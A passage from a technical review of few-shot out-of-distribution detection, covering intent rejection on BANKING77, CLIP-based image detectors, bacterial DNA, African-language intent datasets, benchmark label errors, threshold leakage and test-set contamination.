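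None of the T-Tech figures measures OOD recall, which is hard to measure from ordinary logs. If a customer stops replying, the session counts as automated, whether the problem was solved or the customer gave up, so a misrouted request can look like a success. To find such cases, someone has to label a random sample of the accepted messages. In the earlier example with 5% OOD traffic and 80% recall, only one accepted message in 91 is a missed OOD request, so finding 100 of them would mean reading about 9,100 messages.

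## Experiments on images, medicine and low-resource languages

The experiments on customer messages vary the number of labelled examples, but nearly all of them are in English, which pre-trained language models cover well. In other fields, the pre-training data may contain little that resembles the task. More labelled examples improve the estimates of class centres and thresholds, but they may not supply distinctions that the embeddings lack. Pre-training covers everyday photographs far better than bacterial DNA or Kinyarwanda, so comparing these fields helps separate the effect of having few labelled examples from the effect of having little relevant pre-training data.

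### One labelled outlier per class

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how much pre-training helps with near-OOD images. They took a Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of labelled photographs in about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. The OOD data was CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, deer and trucks. With the Mahalanobis distance, the model reached an AUROC of 0.96, up from a previous best of about 0.85. The researchers also sorted the images by eye and reached about 0.96.

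CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so this was not a few-shot test. The CIFAR-10 classes were new only to the classifier, because the pre-training data, ImageNet-21k, contains many labelled animals and vehicles. A model pre-trained on the same images without labels scored 0.888, compared with 0.931 for one pre-trained with labels, although the two had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100.

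They then tried *outlier exposure*, which means training on some OOD examples. A linear classifier on top of the embeddings had one output for each of the 100 known classes and one for each of the ten outlier classes. Its confidence score was the total probability of the known classes. To balance the training data, they repeated the outlier images, which comes to 500 copies of each when there is only one per class. These are the AUROCs:

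| Labelled images per outlier class | Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.997 |

Using one labelled image from each of the ten outlier classes removed about two thirds of the remaining ranking errors. Fine-tuning on the known classes helped about as much as using ten labelled images from every outlier class.

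Labelled outliers give the detector information about where the OOD inputs lie, which the known classes can't provide. In this experiment, they came from the same ten classes as the test images. The detector only had to recognise that a cat looked more like the one labelled cat than like a known class, rather than that it was unlike anything it knew. This task is close to ordinary few-shot classification. Larson and colleagues' extra class did much worse with 100 OOD training messages, but those were on scattered topics and were much less representative of the test messages.

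A developer can get examples of unsupported inputs when those inputs are predictable. For instance, a bank knows that customers will report stolen cards, whether or not its assistant handles such reports. Fort and colleagues also suggest adding outliers to the training data as a deployed system finds them. Neither approach provides examples of requests that nobody has made before.

Outlier exposure can still help detect unknown classes that were not among the training outliers, particularly if those outliers resemble the known classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with three kinds of outliers and tested them on a fourth, Tiny ImageNet. Artificial near-OOD images helped most, followed by CIFAR-10 and then photographs of house numbers.

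### Bacteria and unseen diseases

Fort and colleagues' second test used bacterial DNA, and pre-training helped much less there. The classifier receives a DNA fragment of 250 letters and must assign it to one of ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The OOD fragments come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. This split is more natural than holding out classes at random, because a laboratory in 2016 would not have known the later classes.

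Fort and colleagues pre-trained a BERT-style model on unlabelled DNA from the known bacterial classes and from 60 others discovered between 2011 and 2016, then fine-tuned it on the known ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.775, compared with about 0.66 for an older neural network. The gain is similar in size to the one on CIFAR, but the result is still poor, even though the model classified known bacteria with 90% accuracy.

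The new model also detected bacterial classes more reliably when they were genetically more distant from the known ones. There was no such relationship with the older network and the same Mahalanobis score.

Real samples make the task even harder, because 60% to 80% of their sequences can come from unknown bacteria. Under the normal model used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.775 accepts about 72% of unknown fragments when it accepts 95% of known ones. If 70% of the fragments in a sample were unknown, about 64% of those the detector accepts would come from unknown bacteria. In a hospital, this error could lead doctors to treat a patient for the wrong organism. But a laboratory would normally have many fragments from each organism and could combine them before deciding.

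With ten labelled fragments from each of the 60 new classes, AUROC rose to 0.86, and the best result was 0.88. But these fragments came from bacteria discovered after 2016, so a laboratory could not have had them at the cut-off date. The figure applies to the period after someone has identified and sequenced a new organism, when the detector needs updating.

An unseen disease that resembles a known one raises the same problem. Suppose a classifier of skin photographs knows moles and other harmless marks but not melanoma. If it accepts a melanoma as a mole, the patient may go without a biopsy, while wrongly refusing to classify a mole usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. We can't estimate how often such errors would happen from results on everyday photographs, because medical images differ from most of what general image models learn from. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Background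 Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say that medical imaging urgently needs few-shot detection, but they test only ordinary photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues' poor results on same-domain OOD inputs are a reason for caution.

### Describing the unknown in words

Recent few-shot detectors for images mostly use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings the embedding of each image close to that of its caption. A developer can classify an image by comparing its embedding $h$ with the embeddings $t_i$ of texts such as "a photo of a cat".

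The same method can represent outliers without any outlier images. If $n_1, \dots, n_M$ are the embeddings of texts that describe things outside the known classes, the confidence score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,n_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the score responds to differences in similarity. Fort and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Given only the names of the known classes, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.695. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised it to 0.947. For house numbers, the single word "number" raised it from 0.931 to 0.997. Names are much easier to collect than images, but they help only if someone can anticipate the outliers.

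Other methods learn the outlier descriptions. Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and train *prompts*, which are sequences of adjustable vectors followed by a class name. They use three kinds:

1. Prompts for the known classes, ending in the class's real name.
2. Prompts for "something else", ending in a class name from another dataset.
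3. Prompts for "something else" in which the name itself is also adjustable.

Training brings the few labelled images closer to the first kind and pushes them away from the other two. Each class also gets its own threshold, based on the mean and standard deviation of its examples' scores, because some classes vary more than others. The standard deviation can't be computed from a single example because the formula divides by zero, so a 1-shot system needs another rule.

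Cai and colleagues get their outliers from the labelled images themselves. Their method, Mambo, learns a prompt for "background" and uses it to find the parts of each image that don't show the labelled object, such as the grass and sky in a photograph of a hen. It then trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all the classes for those parts.

Both papers use ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes of photographs, as the known data, so even one shot means 1,000 labelled images. This table gives FAR@95 on four sets of OOD images:

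| Method | Shots | Plants (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names only | 0 | 30.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Fang, Easwaran and Genest | 1 | 18.8% | 23.3% | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| Fang, Easwaran and Genest | 8 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| Mambo | 1 | 19.7% | 23.4% | 31.0% | 47.4% |
| Mambo | 4 | 11.5% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 47.0% |
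| Mambo | 16 | 13.1% | 18.7% | 26.7% | 42.8% |

One labelled image per class helps considerably, and further images add much less. With Fang, Easwaran and Genest's method, going from one image per class to eight lowers the rate by less than a point on each of the four datasets, but these datasets are all far-OOD.

### Near-OOD images remain difficult

Cai and colleagues also tested near-OOD images, with results ranging from no better than chance to excellent. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes known, Mambo had an AUROC of 0.524 and accepted 88% of near-OOD images. The three other few-shot methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51. With only ten known classes and four images of each, Mambo reached 0.966 on a second "near" test and accepted 13% of OOD images, though that percentage varied by about ten points between runs.

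The two tests measure largely different things. In the easier test, the ten known classes include sports cars, Siamese cats and container ships, and the unknown classes include zebras, canoes and space shuttles. The harder test includes two sets described in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026): SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet categories outside the known 1,000, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that people checked for objects from the known classes. The known classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so an unknown animal can easily resemble one of them.

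However, 0.524 may be too low an estimate. In the same comparison, Mambo's AUROC on far-OOD images was only 0.797, although it scored about 0.97 and 0.89 on two of the three far-OOD datasets in the 16-shot experiments. Cai and colleagues don't give the number of shots for the comparison, and something else in the set-up may also have differed. The background method still has a plausible weakness here, because a model learns little from grass and sky about telling one bird from another.

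Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, published a clearer comparison of near and far in March 2026. Their method, InterNeg, chooses 2,000 outlier words from a large dictionary. A word qualifies if, for every known class, it matches the class's images less well than the class's own name does. During testing, InterNeg also converts images with very low scores into additional outlier descriptions. All the methods in this table use CLIP, with ImageNet-1K as the known data:

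| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FAR@95 | Far FAR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 0.601 | 0.848 | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel (outlier words) | 0.752 | 0.949 | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| AdaNeg (also learns from test images) | 0.767 | 0.964 | 67.5% | 17.3% |
| InterNeg | 0.822 | 0.967 | 65.4% | 17.0% |

InterNeg accepts almost four times as many near-OOD images as far-OOD ones. Outlier words have greatly improved far-OOD detection since the first method in the table, but near-OOD FAR@95 has fallen by only 14 points. One reason may be that InterNeg gives priority to the qualifying words that match the known images least, and these poorly represent classes similar to a known one.

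The paper calls InterNeg "zero-shot" because it doesn't train CLIP, but the method uses 16 images of every known class to choose the words. By the definition used here, that makes it a 16-shot method. It performs worse with one image per class, but four are enough to beat the closest competitor.

A multimodal LLM, which accepts images as well as text, might suggest closer outliers than a dictionary search. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give such a model the name and a typical photograph of each known class and ask it for similar classes not on the list. The photographs kept its suggestions close to the known classes. This hurt far-OOD detection, so they use photographs of known classes only for near-OOD tasks. Their near-OOD test is the easy one with ten and twenty classes, so it can't show whether the suggestions would help with a thousand.

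### Languages with little pre-training data

For low-resource languages, there is good evidence on choosing among known intents but very little on rejecting unsupported requests. Yu, Alabi and colleagues (2025), in *INJONGO*, had native speakers of 16 African languages write requests for 40 intents, including banking ones such as transfers. Each language has 56 training messages per intent. Differences between models on the same language therefore can't come from the number of labels. These are accuracies after fine-tuning:

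| Model | Average of 16 languages | Swahili | Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 84.5% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| mT5 | 87.7% | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| AfriTeVa V2 | 91.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| NLLB-LLM2Vec | 93.4% | 97.4% | 89.2% |

All four models do about equally well in Swahili, but in Kinyarwanda the best model, NLLB-LLM2Vec, leads XLM-RoBERTa by almost 20 points with the same labelled messages. Size may account for some of this lead, because NLLB-LLM2Vec combines a translation model with an 8-billion-parameter LLM. The comparison between mT5 and AfriTeVa V2 is cleaner because they have the same basic design. AfriTeVa's pre-training concentrated on African languages, and its average is four points higher.

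Prompting an LLM doesn't avoid the shortage of data. GPT-4o averaged 70.6% on the African languages and about 81% on English, where it roughly matched the fine-tuned models.

Weak pre-training would probably harm rejection too. If a model represents a language poorly, valid messages get lower confidence scores, so a threshold either rejects many of them or accepts more unsupported requests. A threshold calibrated on English messages would also lose its guarantee in Wolof, because Wolof messages don't resemble the calibration set. These are predictions from the theory and the English results, and they can't be tested on INJONGO because every message in it belongs to a known intent.

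The same is true of the Wolof dataset in *WolBanking77* (Kandji, Precioso and colleagues, 2025). About 90% of people in Senegal speak Wolof. Linguists in Dakar translated 9,791 BANKING77 messages and adapted some terms to local usage. Each of the 77 intents has between 24 and 200 messages. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) lists only two intent datasets that include a Senegalese language, INJONGO and WolBanking77.

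*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tests LLMs on 641 transcribed Wolof requests with ten intents, but it doesn't test rejection. The models are prompted to answer with one of the intents and "nothing else", so a model that recognised an unsupported request would have to disobey the prompt to reject it. Some of the transcripts come from speech recognition software and contain its errors. A detector could easily mistake a garbled but valid request for an unsupported one, which matters in a country where 42% of adults can't read and many customers would speak to an assistant.

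Researchers could fill part of this gap without collecting new messages. WolBanking77 keeps BANKING77's intent labels, so they could withhold the same 27 intents as BANKING77-OOS and train on five or ten messages for each of the others. Running the same models on the English originals would show how much worse they are at rejecting the withheld intents in Wolof when trained on the same number of labelled messages.

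## Checks on the benchmarks and on the comparisons between methods

Much of the evidence on near-OOD detection comes from BANKING77, which has some wrong labels. Many comparisons on it are also uneven because one system had more labelled data, or more help in setting its threshold, than the other.

### Label errors in BANKING77

Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, went looking for errors after their own classifier did unexpectedly badly. They ran two automated checks on the 10,003 training messages:

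1. *Confident learning* trains a classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags messages whose given label looks improbable. It flagged 965 messages, spread over 75 of the 77 intents.
2. A similarity check compares the embeddings of all pairs of messages and flags pairs that are nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.85) but have different labels. It flagged 590 messages.

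Only 127 messages were flagged by both, so the total is 1,428, or 14% of the training set. Ying and Thomas deleted these messages rather than correcting them, and the accuracy of a simple classifier rose from 88.2% to 92.4%.

That gain is weaker evidence of harm from bad labels than it seems. The classifier was tested by cross-validation, so deleting the flagged messages removed them from the test data too. It made about 1,180 errors before the deletion and 650 after. If it had misclassified 37% of the flagged messages, removing them from the test data would explain the whole drop in errors, even if training on cleaner data had no effect. That rate is quite plausible, because one of the two checks flags messages that a similar classifier gets wrong.

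Labels that confident learning flags aren't always wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check labels it had flagged in other datasets, and 51% of those checked were wrong. If the same share of BANKING77's flagged training labels were wrong, about 7% of all its training labels would be wrong.

A classifier trained on thousands of examples can average out errors at this rate, but one trained on five per intent can't. If 7% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, nearly a third of intents will have at least one mislabelled example among their five, and each mislabelled example has a fifth of the weight in the estimated class centre.

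### Held-out intents that fit a known one

Overlapping labels do a different kind of damage once researchers hold out intents. Here are four messages that Ying and Thomas list as similar in meaning, with the status of each label in BANKING77-OOS, the test set of Zhang and colleagues:

| Message | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "How long will it take for me to get my card?" | card_arrival | known |
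| A question about how many days a new card needs to arrive | card_delivery_estimate | held out |
| "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" | lost_or_stolen_card | held out |
| "how many days processing new card?" | contactless_not_working | held out |

A sensible assistant would treat all four as "card_arrival". The benchmark would count three of those answers as missed OOD messages. (These four are training messages, so they don't appear in the test set themselves, but the test messages have the same 77 labels.)

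No detector can get these right except by luck. Suppose a share $q$ of the OOD messages fit a known intent as well as that intent's own messages do. A detector that is otherwise perfect will accept them, and then

$$\text{OOD recall} = 1-q, \qquad \text{AUROC} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

because a mislabelled message beats a random valid one half of the time. With $q = 10\%$, recall stops at 90%, AUROC at 0.95, and FAR@95 can't go below 9.5%. The detector could do better only by being suspicious of exactly those known intents that have a held-out twin, and nothing in its training data tells it which ones those are.

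The ceiling also falls as the known intent ratio rises. If a held-out intent has one twin among the other 76, the chance that the twin is known is 25% when a quarter of the intents are known, 50% when half are, and 76% when three quarters are. So some of the fall in OOD scores at higher ratios, which Xu, Kang and Lü attribute to overlap in meaning, may come from overlap that no method could resolve.

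I doubt that label problems are the main reason BANKING77 results trail those on other public datasets, although Sali and Toraman suggest they explain the gap. With half of the intents known, only about half of the flagged 14% would overlap with a known intent. Even if a method missed all of those, its recall could still reach about 93%, whereas GPT-4o's recall on that kind of split was 66% at best. The 93% is a rough estimate, since Ying and Thomas didn't audit the test messages and a similarity cut-off of 0.85 will miss looser overlaps.

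### Thresholds set with help, and baselines set without it

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) calls the findings on LLMs and fine-tuned models contradictory, since LLMs do better in some of the studies it cites and the smaller fine-tuned models do better in others. Unequal test conditions could explain much of that disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues trained their 5-shot classifiers on 250 banking messages but tuned them on a development set of 2,036, of which 530 came from the same 27 held-out intents as the near-OOD test messages. They used the development set to pick the threshold and to choose among 12 combinations of learning rate and training length, each run ten times. A developer with only five examples per intent would not have a development set like this.

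This kind of *threshold leakage* reveals how strict the threshold should be, but it doesn't make the scores better at separating known from unknown requests. RoBERTa's 83.1% recall came with a threshold that refused half of all ID messages. Under the normal model, a developer who had only ID messages and aimed to accept 95% of them would have got a recall of about 23% from the same scores. Chen and Wang's comparison of Qwen2.5-72B with RoBERTa takes its encoder figures from this study, so the encoder benefited from threshold leakage and the LLM did not.

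Researchers can avoid leakage. *DROID*, for example, calibrates its threshold on ID messages only. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps unknown intents out of both training and validation. It also runs all the competing encoder methods on one platform with the same BERT model and five random seeds.

Sali and Toraman's baseline has the opposite problem. They used the same threshold of 0.9 for their frozen encoder on every dataset:

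| Dataset | Training messages per intent | Baseline's ID F1 | Baseline's OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 130 | 92.7 | 42.5% |
| CLINC150 | 100 | 95.9 | 56.0% |
| DSTC Finance | 15 | 89.2 | 78.5% |
| BIT3 bank | 10 | 74.7 | 81.7% |
| BIT3 insurance | 5 | 72.3 | 85.6% |
| BIT3 telecommunications | 5 | 66.3 | 86.3% |

The less training data the baseline had, the more unknown requests it caught. It is hard to believe that it understood them better. A classifier with little training is probably unsure about everything, so a cut-off of 0.9 is strict for it and lenient for a well-trained one. The low recall on BANKING77 therefore reflects the threshold at least as much as the encoder. (The printed OOD F1 for that row, 61.1, is also impossible: with a recall of 42.5%, F1 can't exceed 59.6 even if every refusal is right.)

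In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the intent names but gave the encoders the full training set. This can show whether a developer with plenty of labels should switch to prompting, but not which kind of model makes better use of a few examples. Liu and colleagues' near-OOD comparison of LLaMA and RoBERTa can't show that either, because it used full data for both models.

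A baseline trained on a few examples per class is a fair comparison for a developer who has only a few, even if it is too weak for one who has thousands. Rodrigues and Vas tested on ATIS, a set of requests about flights, and found that RoBERTa beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 11.8 points when RoBERTa was given all 4,978 training messages. They dismiss an earlier, large LLM advantage as an artefact of a baseline trained on 56 messages. But 56 messages for 22 intents is about 2.5 per intent, which is roughly what a few-shot developer has. Their own 5-shot nearest-neighbour classifier got 28.1% on ATIS, while Claude got 84.1% with no examples.

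### One comparison across papers

Two of these papers tested BANKING77 with half of the intents known, so their results look comparable. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Sali and Toraman. The share of valid messages refused is calculated from recall and F1, and the last column converts both error rates into an AUROC under the normal model.

| System | Labelled messages per known intent | OOD recall | Valid refused | OOD F1 | Implied AUROC |
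|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniNL (encoder) | full data | 78.2% | 15% | 81.2 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5, names only | 0 | 22.2% | 9% | 33.8 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, names only | 0 | 66.0% | 18% | 71.6 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 10 | 54.9% | 4% | 68.9 | 0.90 |
| Hybrid, OOD-focused prompt | full data | 84.0% | 12% | 85.9 | 0.94 |

The full-data encoder has a much higher OOD F1 than GPT-4o, which scored between 67.0 and 71.6 across six prompts. A second encoder, KNN-CL, scored 82.0, but its row contains an error, since its overall accuracy is lower than both its accuracy on known messages and its accuracy on unknown ones. A third encoder, SCL, scored only 68.3, so full training data doesn't guarantee a high score.

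By the measure in the last column, GPT-4o with ten examples per intent separates known from unknown requests about as well as UniNL does with the full training set. Its F1 is lower because it rejects so few requests. This comparison is more interesting for few-shot detection, but it is uncertain because the papers held out different intents and Sali and Toraman kept only 10 test messages per intent instead of 40. With about 385 unknown messages, sampling error alone gives GPT-4o's recall a margin of roughly five points either way.

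Results also vary with the choice of intents. In a separate experiment with 40 known and 20 unknown intents, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same kind of prompt and got a recall of 31.9%. This is ten percentage points higher than in the table, although the number of known intents was nearly the same.

The table also overstates the hybrid's lead over UniNL. Sali and Toraman tried three hybrid prompts, which scored 75.0, 80.2 and 85.9, and the table shows only the best. A developer who had to choose a prompt in advance would have scored 80.4 on average, slightly below UniNL. Selecting the best result after seeing the test scores is common. For example, *DeepOpen* (2026) reports the best of three training runs as its headline BANKING77 figure and states that its error margins don't account for that selection.

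The table shows that GPT-3.5 with names alone was clearly worse than the other systems. The better hybrid prompts and GPT-4o alone were tested on the same split, so the table also shows that those prompts achieved higher F1. It does not establish the order of UniNL, GPT-4o with examples and the hybrid.

Sali and Toraman treat the rise in F1 from 33.8 with GPT-3.5 to 71.6 with GPT-4o as impressive progress, while noting that the prompts and splits differed. Those differences could have a large effect on the score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompt moved Llama 2's OOD F1 between 40.7 and 56.6. The second GPT-3.5 experiment, adjusted to an equal mix of known and unknown messages, corresponds to an F1 of about 44 instead of 34. If both effects favoured GPT-4o, they could account for about 26 of the 38 points. GPT-4o also had to pick a tool, so it couldn't lose points by answering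 in the wrong format.

The only comparison of model generations on the same split shows a much smaller difference. With 20 known intents, GPT-3.5 scored 61.0 and GPT-4 scored 63.3. GPT-4o may well be a real improvement on both, but the 38-point difference does not measure how large that improvement is.

Small test samples can mislead in ordinary classification too. *RuleChef* (2026) reports over 98% accuracy for a prompted LLM, Kimi K2, on 200 BANKING77 messages from 25 intents. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options, on almost the whole test set with all 77 intents. The models differ, but choosing among 77 intents is also harder than choosing among 25.

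### Has the model seen the test?

BANKING77 has been public since 2020, so the training data of an LLM trained on web text may include its messages, its labels, or both. This problem is known as *contamination*. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes a range of severity, from training data that contains information about a benchmark to training data that contains its test examples with the answers. RoBERTa came out in 2019, so its original pre-training can't have included BANKING77, and any advantage from contamination goes to the LLMs.

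Even the mild form matters for near-OOD detection, because an intent held out of the prompt may already be familiar to the model from training. Suppose an LLM has learned the 77 intent names, and a customer reports a stolen card when "lost_or_stolen_card" isn't among the options. The model may label the message as OOD because it has learned that a separate category exists for stolen cards.

There appears to be no published test of whether this happens with BANKING77's held-out intents, and the general-purpose tests have weaknesses:

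- Asking a model to recite the data can miss contamination. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) found almost no verbatim recall of two very well-known tables, although its own method pointed to contamination.
- *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) takes a statistical approach, checking whether a model finds the published order of a dataset more probable than shuffled orders. For intents, the shuffling would have to stay within each class, because a file sorted by intent is more predictable to any model.
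- *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) warns that methods which don't search the training data have proved ineffective at detecting contamination accurately. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search it.

Deußer and colleagues faced the same limit with Jev. Their probes ruled out shallow memorisation of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but not memorisation of question-answer pairs.

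Sali and Toraman's private BIT3 banking messages provide an indirect check for contamination. If GPT-4o depended on having seen BANKING77, it should do worse on BIT3. With ten examples per intent, it caught 84.3% of BIT3's unknown requests and refused about 10% of valid ones. These rates imply that it separated the two better than on BANKING77, even though BIT3 has more intents. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-4o's results, but BIT3's labels are also cleaner, which could hide a modest benefit from contamination on the public data.

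*Hubble* (2025) gives some reason to expect the benefit to be narrow. It planted test questions in the training data, and the models did not transfer what they had learned to nearly identical questions with the opposite answer. If intent data behave similarly, rewording the test messages would remove much of the advantage. A quick test of the label list is to show a model the 50 known intents of BANKING77-OOS and ask it to name the other 27. If it produces "card_swallowed" and "verify_source_of_funds" word for word, the held-out intents are not new to it.

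### A matched experiment

A fair comparison of encoders, fine-tuned LLMs, prompted LLMs and hybrids would need roughly the following:

1. *Checked messages.* People read every held-out message and remove those that a known intent would cover. Some of the unknown requests are newly written or private, so that no model can have seen them.
2. *The same examples.* Every system gets the same one, five or ten messages per intent, as training data or in the prompt, with several random draws and several choices of held-out intents.
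3. *The same calibration data.* Every system sets its threshold on the same extra ID messages, which count towards the labelling budget, and sees no OOD messages.
4. *A score from every system.* Deußer and colleagues show how to get one from an open LLM. They give each option a one-token code and read off the probabilities of the codes, without generating any text.
5. *The same near and far test messages*, with separate results for each, and costs for each kind of error fixed in advance.

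The costs can decide the ranking. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD traffic, $r$ the OOD recall, $f$ the share of valid messages refused, and $c$ the cost of a missed OOD message, counting a wrongful refusal as 1. Leaving aside valid messages sent to the wrong intent, the expected cost per message is

$$C = \pi(1-r)\,c + (1-\pi)f$$

At the 5-shot error rates on BANKING77-OOS, if 50 of 1,000 messages were OOD, RoBERTa with its leaked threshold would miss 8 of them and wrongly refuse 494 other messages. Qwen2.5-72B would miss 27 and wrongly refuse 41. RoBERTa is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a miss is more than about 54 times as bad, it would be better still to refuse everything and send every customer to a person.

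The test also has to be large enough to detect differences between methods. In the comparison by Grote and colleagues, either the LLMs or the small classifiers, but not both, were right on 41% of unknown messages. With that much disagreement, a test needs about 1,300 unknown messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in recall at the 5% significance level. BANKING77-OOS has 1,080, and Sali and Toraman's BANKING77 test had about 385. A method's results on messages from the same intent also tend to be correlated, so adding more held-out intents would help more than adding more messages from each.

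No study from 2025 or 2026 covered here meets all these conditions. Grote and colleagues come closest on the examples, since they gave their LLMs and small classifiers the same five labelled messages per intent, but their LLMs produced no adjustable score. Arshinov and colleagues use a few-shot protocol, but they put held-out intents and messages from another dataset into one test and pool the results. Zou and colleagues control the splits and validation data carefully, but their study isn't few-shot. Deußer and colleagues sent identical requests to three models and published every response, but they gave the models no examples and held out no banking intents. Cost is not much of an obstacle, at least for prompting, since Deußer and colleagues spent less than ten dollars on their 346,009 requests to Jev.
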